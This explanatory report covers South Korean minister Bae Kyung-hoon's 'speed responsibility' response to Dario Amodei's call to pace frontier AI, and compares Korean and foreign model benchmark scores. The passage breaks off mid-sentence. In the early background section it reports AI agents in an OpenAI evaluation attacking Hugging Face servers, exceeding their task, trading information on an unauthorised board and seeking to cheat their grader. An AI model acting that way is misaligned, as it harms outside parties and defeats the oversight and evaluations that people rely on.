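# South Korea's Science Minister on Why Korea Cannot Afford to Slow AI Development (September 2026)

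## What was the minister responding to?

On 16 September 2026 Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), wrote on social media that his country "cannot afford to slow down AI right now". He was responding to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, who four days earlier had asked the companies that build the most advanced AI to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The heads of three rival companies had publicly backed Amodei. Bae instead proposed "speed responsibility" for Korea, which meant developing and using AI fast while building safeguards just as fast.

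Before President Lee Jae-myung made him science minister in July 2025, Bae had led LG AI Research, the LG conglomerate's AI laboratory, since its founding in December 2020. His staff there built EXAONE, one of the best-known Korean AI models. In October 2025 a government reorganisation raised the minister's post to deputy prime minister, whose holder coordinates other ministries on science and AI policy.

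As minister, Bae took on the Lee government's goal of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, which the previous government of Yoon Suk Yeol had already adopted in 2024. Since the United States and China hold the first two places, Korea is in practice competing for third. Bae therefore read the American proposal from the position of the official responsible for catching up, and of someone who had spent more than four years running a laboratory that was behind its competitors.

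### The technical terms

A *foundation model* is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, from translation to writing software. A *frontier model* is a foundation model at or near the highest level of ability anyone has reached at the time. Because that level keeps rising, a model at the frontier in 2024 would be nowhere near it in 2026, and a company can drop out of the leading group if it stops improving its models.

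Training sets very many numerical values inside a model, called parameters or "weights". The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model on their own machines and alter it.

That computing power comes mostly from *GPUs*, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images, which requires many small calculations at once, as does training an AI model. The American company Nvidia sells most of them. Two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make much of the memory that AI chips depend on, so Korea has a large stake in how fast others build AI, regardless of how well its own models do.

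*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can do. Researchers have no agreed test for it. *Superintelligence* means a system well beyond human ability, and fear of it set off the events of September.

### The days before the essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the two companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post with a count of 172 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right about what people at the company believed. Hubinger himself estimated a more than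 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Such percentages are personal judgements, as Mok points out, and nobody can check them against a record. The other event behind the essay was an attack by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, the agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation on 26 August. *"이대론 인류멸종" VS "中 감속할까"…빅테크 덮친 'AI 속도조절' 딜레마* (오 and 윤, 2026), a report for the Korean news agency Newsis, gives METR's figure of about 700 agents. The agents had gone beyond their assigned task, traded information on an unauthorised message board and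 looked for ways to cheat the system that graded them.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on the morning of Saturday 12 September in the United States, which was 11 p.m. in Seoul. Its central request is that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he added that progress would still seem fast. By pacing, he meant that companies should take the time they need to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so. He was not calling for a halt to training or technical progress.

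Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he worried that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had done little economic damage. He feared that in six to twelve months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. That forecast is his own extrapolation from one serious incident and several milder ones, some of them at Anthropic.

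Amodei also explained why he had rejected the same idea in 2023, when many researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models. He thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, and safety researchers would have had nothing useful to do. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those failures directly. In his view, an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. As he said himself, the argument depends on how the companies would use the time.

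His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
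2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, Amodei wrote, and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify that the parties comply.

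Anthropic immediately committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, but the remaining steps depended on people he did not control. In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

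### Those who are behind

Amodei was worried about China, which trailed the United States in AI. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his view that democracies can safely slow down only by the length of the lead that American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. With a hypothetical lead of nine months, they could slow down by nine months in total, and any further delay would let China pull ahead. Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would put democracies in grave danger because China could come to dominate them militarily.

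Anything that lengthens the American lead therefore also lengthens the time available for safety work. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Beijing responded with hostility within two days.

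Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. One country may have the model with the best test scores while another uses more AI in its factories and hospitals. The objection is good because a plan that bases the permitted delay on the size of a lead needs a way to measure that lead.

Korea's position under the plan is less clear than China's. Read literally, the first two steps apply to frontier companies, so a Korean developer whose models trail the best would not have to slow down. If it reached the frontier, as the Korean government wants, the second step would apply to it because Korea is a democracy. Amodei also promised the leading developers that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was reassuring American readers,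 but readers in a country trying to catch up could take the promise as a plan to keep their country behind.

### How far the other company heads agreed

Three heads of rival companies responded on the day the essay appeared. By mid-afternoon, Murphy (2026) had described two of them as supporters in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Their statements are brief and commit them to different things.

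Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after publication. He then repeated his long-standing view that AGI is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Musk had also signed the 2023 letter. His three-word endorsement does not make clear which parts of the three-step plan he accepted, or commit his own company to any action.

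Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the aim in Amodei's own phrase, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Gibson reports that Altman had told employees the company was considering slowing its development, and that OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen the safeguards. Mok describes an interview released the same day in which Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

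Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied later, in the evening, and worded his response more carefully. He wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". He linked it to Google DeepMind's recent proposal for an industry-wide standards body for frontier AI. He was the only one of the three to name an institution that might do the coordinating, or to say openly that the plan was unfinished.

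The companies had agreed on a direction but not on a speed, a date or a way of enforcing either, and only Anthropic had bound itself to one of the three steps. Mok says the posts were timed so neatly that they "almost seem coordinated", and warns that competitive, financial and political interests were involved as well as fear. The posts appeared overnight and on Sunday morning in Korea. By Monday, 오 and 윤 were describing rival executives as having all sided with Amodei, which obscured much of the difference between Musk's three words and Hassabis's reservations.

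### The case against a common slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, came out against coordination in a post on X on Tuesday 15 September, without naming any other company. In the post, quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that every laboratory has both the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace lets it train its models safely. He attributed part of the incentive to legal liability. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he attributed the rest to customers, who will not want agents that fail to do what they ask. His example was Meta's agent, Muse, which the company had held back for several months until it was satisfied that the product was safe, without first asking its rivals to do the same.

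Meta's delay is weaker evidence than Zuckerberg suggested. It shows that a company will sometimes choose to slow a product down, but Amodei was concerned about harm to people who are not the customer, such as the owners of the servers at Hugging Face, and about the pressure on a company whose rivals do not wait. On one point, the two men were closer than the headlines suggested. Zuckerberg also thought it unwise to race towards recursive self-improvement, and he said that companies should commit most of their computing power to serving people instead.

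Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke the same day at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He said that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one and saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown. Huang sells the chips used to develop AI, so he has a commercial interest in fast development. His position was also more flexible than that phrase suggests. Some weeks earlier he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*), though soon after the conference he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

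Amodei had spoken on the same stage earlier that day. He said companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value they could get from AI even if all development froze. He offered no source for the figure. If it is roughly right, a business or country that is behind has much to gain from existing models.

Zuckerberg and Huang spoke on Tuesday in the United States, which overlapped with Wednesday in Korea, the day Bae wrote, so it is unclear whether he had seen their remarks. Their view that speed and safety can go together is close to his own. However, they were speaking for companies, while Bae was speaking for a country that was not yet among the leaders in AI.

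### The first reactions in Korea

Korean newspapers translated pacing as *sokdo jojeol*, "speed control". On Monday 14 September, the news site Newsway published 이 (2026), *"왜 하필 지금?"···앞서 달리는 AI 빅4의 수상한 '속도조절론'*, whose headline begins "Why now, of all times?" The report relayed the suspicion that the leading companies wanted everyone to slow down together to protect their lead. The same day, the KOSPI, Korea's main share index, fell by more than 3%, and Samsung Electronics and SK hynix fell too, although 오 and 윤 note that some analysts also blamed tension in the Middle East. By Tuesday evening, The Korea Herald, the country's largest English-language daily, had written an editorial on the subject, *AI acceleration* (2026), for the next morning's paper, and the minister in charge of making Korea a top-three AI power had yet to say whether the call to slow down applied to Korea.

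## What did he say, and what does "speed responsibility" mean?

By early afternoon on Wednesday 16 September, Bae had answered in a post titled "What AI needs is not speed control but speed responsibility". The two Korean terms, *sokdo jojeol* and *sokdo chaegim*, share their first word, so the title reads as a correction of "speed control", the phrase newspapers had been using. Two Korean reports quote the post at length: 안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*, and 김 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "대한민국 AI 시계 늦추지 않겠다"…'속도책임' 제시*. A Chinese translation by the financial news agency Cailianshe, published by 东方财富网 as *AI发展“减速”呼声渐起 韩国副总理明确表态“不能慢下来”* (2026), follows most of the post in order and includes some sentences the Korean reports left out.

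### The post in order

Bae began by saying that people had argued about slowing AI before. He then listed problems he thought Korea had to take seriously: the huge investment race among the leading companies, the difficulty of getting and using data, the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI, and the disagreements over knowledge distillation, on which he took no side. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. It lets a developer with less computing power cheaply acquire some of a stronger model's abilities, and the developers of strong models often regard it as copying.

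Of the four problems, only high-impact AI concerns harm that AI systems themselves might do to people. Korea's AI Basic Act also uses "high-impact" as a legal category, which covers systems in fields such as health care where errors can harm life, safety or basic rights. If Bae meant the legal term, he was thinking more of AI used for sensitive work than of AI that escapes human control.

Foreign media picked up his next sentence, "We have no room to slow the speed of AI right now." The Korean noun is *yeoyu*, which can mean room, slack or leisure, and translations differ. In the English version, Korea cannot "afford" a slowdown. In 新浪网's *韩国副总理裴庆勋：韩国必须持续推动AI发展，不能停也不能慢* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, it cannot bear the cost of one. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae*, which relays the Korean agency Yonhap, it lacks the "luxury". Bae's own wording describes a country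 with no slack and does not refer to any particular cost. He explained why there was no slack only in the sentences that followed.

Bae first said he wanted Korean developers to go beyond large language models, which work with text, so that AI could see, understand and act on industrial sites. Vision-language models also take in images, and vision-language-action models turn images and text into movement, such as that of a robot arm. He also wanted the country to prepare for AI in every industry and in daily life. This is a case for widening the range of Korean AI, and a country could probably do a good deal of that with models well short of the world's best.

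Bae wrote that the gap between countries with frontier AI close to AGI and countries without it would be more than technical, and could affect industrial competitiveness, the economy, security and a nation's future. His case depends on the argument that a leading country adjusting its speed is "an entirely different matter" from a country slowing down while it has to catch up and create new markets.

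In Bae's sentence, the leader "adjusts" its speed, which is neutral, while the follower "lowers" it, which implies a loss. In the longer quotation that 김 gives, the follower also lowers its speed *seuseuro*, of its own accord. Bae was objecting to a country slowing down by itself, whereas Amodei had mainly proposed that developers slow down together.

Bae immediately added that he was not arguing for speed regardless of the risks, according to 东方财富网. He said Korea should develop AI both faster and more safely, and that the faster AI develops, the faster Korea must establish safety and trust. He wanted technical and institutional safeguards for deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or sound), cybersecurity, personal data and changes in employment. He compared AI policy to driving, saying Korea should accelerate boldly in research and industrial use but needs working brakes against the risks.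 "Speed is competitiveness and safety is sustainability," he wrote, and he denied that Korea had to choose between them.

He finished by listing the government's programmes: preparations for carrying out the AI Basic Act, the Independent Foundation Model project, a public service called "AI for Everyone", a project for models specialised in security, and the Frontier AI project. The ministry planned to invest 4.7 trillion won in the Frontier AI project, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). The Act and the security models could count as part of the brake, while the other three belong to the accelerator. Bae promised to announce the next stage of the Independent Foundation Model project and the direction of the frontier model soon. He closed by saying that he would not slow Korea's AI clock and that the country would go "faster, but safer".

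### How the post travelled abroad

Both Korean headlines contain the term "speed responsibility". Most foreign headlines kept the message about speed and left out safety. The Egyptian newspaper الشروق wrote in *نائب رئيس وزراء كوريا الجنوبية* (2026) that Korea would continue "without stopping or delay". 新浪网 wrote that Korea could neither stop nor slow down, and 凤凰网's *韩国副总理：不能放缓AI发展 将尽全力推进AI技术* (2026) that it would push AI forward with all its strength. The headlines of 东方财富网 and Anadolu Ajansı also leave out safety, although both articles mention it further down. The phrase about stopping and delay seems to be a reporter's summary, since neither 안 nor 김 quotes Bae using it.

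A translation error in 凤凰网 and 新浪网 made Bae sound less determined. Both have him closing with a promise that Korea would not let its AI clock run *backwards*. In Korean, he promised not to let it slow down, which is a much stronger commitment. Chinese readers could also have seen a headline that was blunter than his post.

新浪网 and 东方财富网 also place Bae closer to Zuckerberg and Huang than to Amodei. The comparison is fair on speed. But according to both articles, Zuckerberg and Huang's camp believes AI can progress safely without new laws or regulation, while Bae listed preparations for implementing a law among his own programmes.

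### The argument in numbered steps

Bae was writing a short post and left some of his reasoning unsaid. With the gaps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Countries with frontier AI close to AGI may pull ahead of the others in industry, economic strength and security as well as in technology.
2. Korea does not yet have such AI. It has to catch up and create new markets at the same time.
3. A leader can adjust its speed and keep its position, but a follower that lowers its own speed falls further behind or loses the chance to catch up.
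4. Korea can build safeguards as fast as AI develops, so it does not need to slow AI down to keep it safe.
5. Therefore Korea should not slow down. It should develop and use AI faster, and build safeguards faster too.

Bae stated the first two premises openly. He stated only part of the third, calling the two cases entirely different without explaining what a follower would lose. The fourth is the weakest. He wrote that safeguards *must* come faster, but the conclusion holds only if they *can*. If they cannot, Korea has to choose between speed and safety.

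Bae's conclusion is also stronger than his first premise supports. He wrote that the gap *could* spread to the economy and security, but concluded that Korea has *no* room to slow down. To justify that conclusion, he would have to weigh the possible loss from being slow against the possible harm from being fast, and he did not attempt that in the post.

### Where Bae and Amodei disagree

Both men want safety work to keep up with AI. If AI is improving faster than people's ability to control it, people can slow AI development or speed up work on controls. Amodei relies mainly on slowing development, while Bae relies entirely on speeding up the controls.

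| | Amodei's pacing proposal | Bae's speed responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Frontier companies, then governments | Korea's government, researchers and industry |
| Research on more capable models | Slower, within common limits | Faster |
| Use of existing AI | No request to slow down | Faster |
| If safeguards fall behind | Developers take more time | Korea builds safeguards faster |
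| Who checks | Outside evaluators inside each company | Nobody named |
| Dangers emphasised | Self-improving AI, agents out of control | Deepfakes, cyberattacks, loss of privacy, changes in jobs |

Amodei and Bae contradict each other on what to do when safeguards fall behind. Amodei wants the developer to take the time it needs, while Bae allowed no such delay for Korea. They conflict less on research than the titles suggest, because the pacing proposal would bind a Korean developer only once it reached the frontier. They do not conflict on the use of existing AI.

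Bae and Amodei largely addressed different dangers. Korean readers had known Amodei's reasons since Sunday evening, when 진 (2026), in *"이대로 가면 인류 위험"…앤트로픽 제안에 오픈AI·xAI·구글도 AI 개발 속도 조절 선언*, named self-improving AI and hacking by agents as the causes of the alarm. On Monday 오 and 윤 put human extinction in their headline. Bae mentioned neither self-improving AI nor hacking by agents by name. His term "cybersecurity" could cover rogue agents, and "unpredictable risks" could cover almost anything, but the safeguards he asked for were mostly against familiar harms.

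This affects how believable the fourth premise is. Deepfakes and leaks of personal data usually come from people misusing or mishandling AI that works as designed. Better laws, policing and detection can reduce those harms without slowing research. With an AI system that resists control, the research itself creates some of the danger, and a developer may not know which safeguard the system needs until it exists. Bae's claim that speed and safety can increase together is therefore much easier to accept for the risks he lists than for Amodei's.

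### Where the brake would apply

Bae applies the accelerator to research and industrial use but the brake to "risks". Because the two don't act on the same thing, as they do in a car, it is unclear whether anyone would ever have to slow down. The day after the post, 김 (2026), in *[AI 속도 논쟁③] "200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까* asked people in Korean industry and universities where a brake should go.

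Park Ji-hwan, head of the Korean company ThinkforBL, also used cars as an example. Engineers build cars that can exceed 200 kilometres an hour, he said, but the law limits them to 80 or 100 on the road, and some vans have a lower top speed built in. He thought researchers should likewise keep making AI more capable while society decides separately how far people may use it. Yoo Chang-dong, a professor of electrical engineering at the Korean university KAIST, said companies would continue their research but confirm that a product was safe before releasing it to the public, and adjust their speed accordingly.

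This gives speed responsibility a definite meaning that Bae's post lacks, and a company could follow it. It would also need tests, and Yoo said Korea still had to prepare evaluation standards and benchmark data (standard sets of test questions). Kim Ji-hoon, who runs the AI business of the mobile operator SK Telecom, told 김 that the rules for AI agents were at an early stage while the agents' abilities were rising quickly. His company was considering which tasks an agent could perform without asking and which would need the user's separate approval.

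However, a check at release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were under evaluation and not in use by customers. Dangers of that kind require a check earlier, during development, but that is the stage at which Bae and the people 김 interviewed want Korea to keep moving fast.

### Lee Won-tae's definition

Lee Won-tae, who chairs the security panel of the National AI Strategy Committee, defined the idea more fully on 1 October, two weeks after the post. He said at a committee seminar that frontier models and industrial use should not slow down, and that Korea should instead make "the speed of responsibility" greater than the speed at which risk grows. He named verification, incident reporting and resilience as the three parts of that responsibility. His remarks appear in 김 (2026), *AI 속도조절 안돼…추격 멈추지 말고 안전 역량 키워야*.

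Lee had changed Bae's phrase from "speed responsibility" to "the speed of responsibility", which is an improvement. Bae asked for safeguards to speed up as AI does, but safeguards that grow only as fast as AI never close an existing gap. If, for illustration, AI is at level 2 and safeguards are adequate for level 1, doubling both in a year brings them to 4 and 2, which also doubles the gap. Lee's version, in which safeguards outpace the risk, would eventually close it. *국가AI전략위, AI 개발 속도 논의…'속도 책임론' 강조* (김, 2026) gives the committee's looser version of the idea, which is to continue development while acquiring the technology and institutions to evaluate models and control them when something goes wrong.

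It is realistic to include resilience, the ability to recover from an accident. Shin Jeong-kyu, head of the Korean AI company Lablup, told Kim in September that he expected at least one big accident that no precaution would prevent, and could only hope it would not be fatal. But only verification beforehand helps with an irreversible accident, because incident reporting and resilience help only when people can recover.

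Applying Lee's definition requires measuring how fast risk is growing, and he proposed no way to do that. Choi Dae-sun, who directs the AI safety research centre at Soongsil University in Seoul, explained at the seminar why this is difficult. Existing rules sort AI mainly by its field of use or the amount of computing, as 김 reports, and Choi thought frontier models were too general and too unpredictable for that to be enough. In one of his experiments, the same model became much better at cybersecurity tasks once he combined it with an agent. The risk rose without anyone training a new model, and testing the model alone would have missed the increase.

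Neither Bae nor Lee set a threshold of ability or risk at which a developer would have to act differently. They also did not say who would judge whether safeguards were keeping up, or by when. Bae was writing on social media, where a regulation would not be expected. Amodei's essay did not give a figure for the right pace either, but outsiders can check its first step, which is for companies to give evaluators permanent access. In Bae's post, outsiders can check only the promises to announce and prepare programmes.

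Lee came closest to naming a condition for stopping when he said that safety was not the opposite of acceleration and "may be a condition" of it. Taken literally, that would mean acceleration has to wait wherever verification has fallen behind. But at the same seminar he said that Korea's AI clock can never stop, and he did not explain which statement should take priority if the two conflict.

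## How far behind the leaders are Korea's AI models?

Bae argues from the premise that Korea is still catching up, and independent tests support him. In mid-August 2026, a month before his post, the best Korean model scored 47 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while the best American model scored 63. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports this comparison, citing Bae's own ministry. Three other Korean models scored between 31 and 37. All four Korean teams built their models with state support, in the Independent Foundation Model project.

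### How the state contest works

The government announced the project in June 2025. It wanted a model that Korean organisations could train, alter and run without depending on a foreign laboratory. Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage.

The state helps the teams with chips, data and researchers. For the first round, it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver and shared them among the other three teams, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts for all the teams to use, and gave each team about $2 million to buy its own. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only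 Upstage accepted.

About every six months, the ministry evaluates the newest models, drops one team and gives the remaining teams more chips. The plan was to cut the number of teams from five to four, then three, then two, and to support the last two until the end of 2027. The teams' target is at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models from the preceding six months, as 이 (2026) explains in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

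Performance has no natural unit, so the ministry has to choose a test before it can calculate 95% of the leading model's performance. In August, it put the required score on the Intelligence Index above 57. Korean models' scores ranged from about half to about 75% of the top American score. A model that scored above 57 might still have been less than 95% as useful as the leader, because the last few points may come from the difficult tasks for which people most want a leading model. In October, Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible for the project, called the 95% standard vague. He said the ministry was discussing a more concrete goal with experts for the separate Frontier AI project.

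### The first evaluation

In its January 2026 evaluation, the ministry awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for users' opinions. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* that LG AI Research came first in all three parts, with 33.6 of the 40 benchmark points. NC AI finished last and was eliminated.

The ministry also disqualified Naver, whose score was high enough to continue, for using encoders from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Encoders are separate neural networks that turn images or sound into a form the main language model can process. Naver said it had developed its own encoders and could replace the Chinese ones at any time. According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry had been unclear about what teams could borrow, and settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Teams could use foreign designs, but had to train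 every component themselves from scratch.

The project lost Naver, one of three teams that had trained large language models before ChatGPT appeared, for a reason unrelated to how capable its model was. The decision makes sense only if independence from foreign technology is a goal in its own right, because a team free to build on the best Chinese open-weight model would probably get closer to the frontier sooner.

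The ministry held an extra competition for the vacant place, which Motif Technologies won. Motif was a start-up of about 30 people, founded in February 2025.

### The second evaluation

On 18 August the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced to the third round and Motif was out. Nine days later it published all the scores, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The figures below come from *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) and *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

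| Team | Intelligence Index, raw score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35.0 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37.4 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47.4 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The Intelligence Index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. It combined nine tests, which covered coding, scientific reasoning, factual accuracy and the use of software tools to do a bank's work, among other skills. The other 15 points came from the National Information Society Agency, a public body, which ran its own tests of mathematics, Korean, safety and other subjects. All four teams scored between 12.7 and 13.4 on the agency's tests, with Motif last. The tests were apparently too easy to show much difference between the models.

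Ten outside experts from universities, industry and research institutes judged each team's technology, achievements, plans and likely benefit to others. Two groups of users, 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, then rated the models from 1 to 5.

Motif had therefore lost its place by 3.2 points, although it won the index by ten. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) attributes this partly to how the ministry converted the scores. The ministry treated the index as a mark out of 100 and divided it by four, which reduced Motif's lead over LG from about 16 points to about 4. No model anywhere had scored above 63, which put much of the 25-point scale out of reach.

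The choice of scoring formula determined which team was eliminated. If the ministry had given the best of the four models the full 25 points, scaled the others in proportion and left everything else unchanged, Motif would have finished with about 78.9 points and LG with about 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated. That formula would have been no more neutral than the ministry's, because it would have widened the score differences in only one part of the evaluation. The ministry says it consulted the teams several times and that none objected to the final rules.

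Motif complained that the users knew which company had made each model and might have preferred a famous name. Kan and colleagues make the same criticism, and add that outsiders don't know what tasks the users tried. A blind test would have been easy to arrange and would have settled the question. But Upstage is a start-up too, and the public gave it an average of about 3.6 out of 5, close to LG's 3.8 and well above Motif's 2.9, so brand names alone are unlikely to explain Motif's lower score. The start-up heads, at least, were rating websites that the teams had built around their models, so a strong model on an awkward site could have scored badly.

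A less flattering explanation for Motif's result is that a developer can train a model to do well on known tests without making it equally good at other work, which Korean engineers call "benchmaxxing". Before the result, a ministry official told 서 that the evaluation would consider whether a model was tuned too heavily to particular tests. The users' marks are consistent with Motif having done this but do not prove it. Kan and colleagues found Motif's last place baffling even allowing for some tuning, because a ten-point gap on this index has almost always come with a large difference in ability.

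The three remaining teams each receive about 1,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs for the third round, up from about 768. In August their models were 26 to 32 points behind the best American model, so the state was now supporting teams considerably further behind than the company it had dropped.

### The distance from American and Chinese models

Chinese models are a more useful comparison for Korea than American ones, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models and Ryu has said that matching the richest American companies is unrealistic. On 17 August, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that two of the leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 53. That is six points above Motif.

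The score in Willison's title is harder for the Korean teams to explain. Bae's ministry has stressed the size of the leaders' models, and Kim (2026), in *AAII*, contrasts Korean models of 300 to 750 billion parameters with American ones of several trillion. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, outscored all of the Korean models. Motif's model, with 314 billion, also beat LG's, with 750 billion. More chips would help the Korean teams, but how a developer trains a model also matters a lot.

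Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, and scores from different editions are not comparable. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked below a Meta model one day and second in the world the next because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests, according to 장 (2026) in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*. George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, told 장 that the revision had nothing to do with Motif. The revision doubled the share of private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, from 20% to 40%.

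In the next major edition, published on 27 October, the private share rose to 60%. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points. The two best models with published weights, both Chinese, each scored 32. The announcement names no Korean model, but any Korean open-weight model that the company had retested by then must have scored 32 or less, which is at most 55% of the leader's score.

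The best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights not yet released), scored 46, which was 12 points behind the leader. In the previous edition, the best open model was 3 points behind. One possible reason for the wider gap is that some models had been tuned to the public questions, which would help them less on the private ones. Another is that open-weight models may be weaker at long scientific tasks, which the new edition added and on which most of them did very badly. Either way, the August scores may have made Motif look closer to the frontier than it was.

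By late November, all fifteen models that Artificial Analysis had chosen to compare on its front page were American or Chinese. The comparison is not a full ranking, but no Korean model was prominent enough to be included.

Ryu said on 18 August that the gap between the project's models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. At the same briefing he said the government wanted to reorganise its support because the leading models were advancing so fast. The state had spent more than 200 billion won on the project up to the second evaluation, and Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) attributed the rethink to a judgement that the project could not keep up. Ryu's two statements are compatible if Motif accounts for much of the narrowing, but the ministry eliminated Motif the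 same day.

### What a lag of a few months means

Motif estimated in July that it had reduced its lag behind the world's leading models to between three and five months, according to 서 (2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*. Motif was about to face a government evaluation, so it had good reason to choose a favourable figure. The estimate covers only Motif, and the teams still in the contest had lower scores and were presumably further behind.

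Such an estimate can quickly go out of date, as events of the following month show. On 21 July a preview of Motif's model scored 44, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By 17 August Motif's finished model had reached 47, but a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached 53, leaving Motif six points behind.

The leading model also changes often. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own index of model ability, found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. So a developer five months behind is probably trying to match a model that has already lost the lead.

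METR's figures can be used to convert a lag in time into a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks.

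If a developer follows the same path as the leaders but *m* months later, the leaders' horizon is 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long as its own. With the leaders at 27 hours, that gives:

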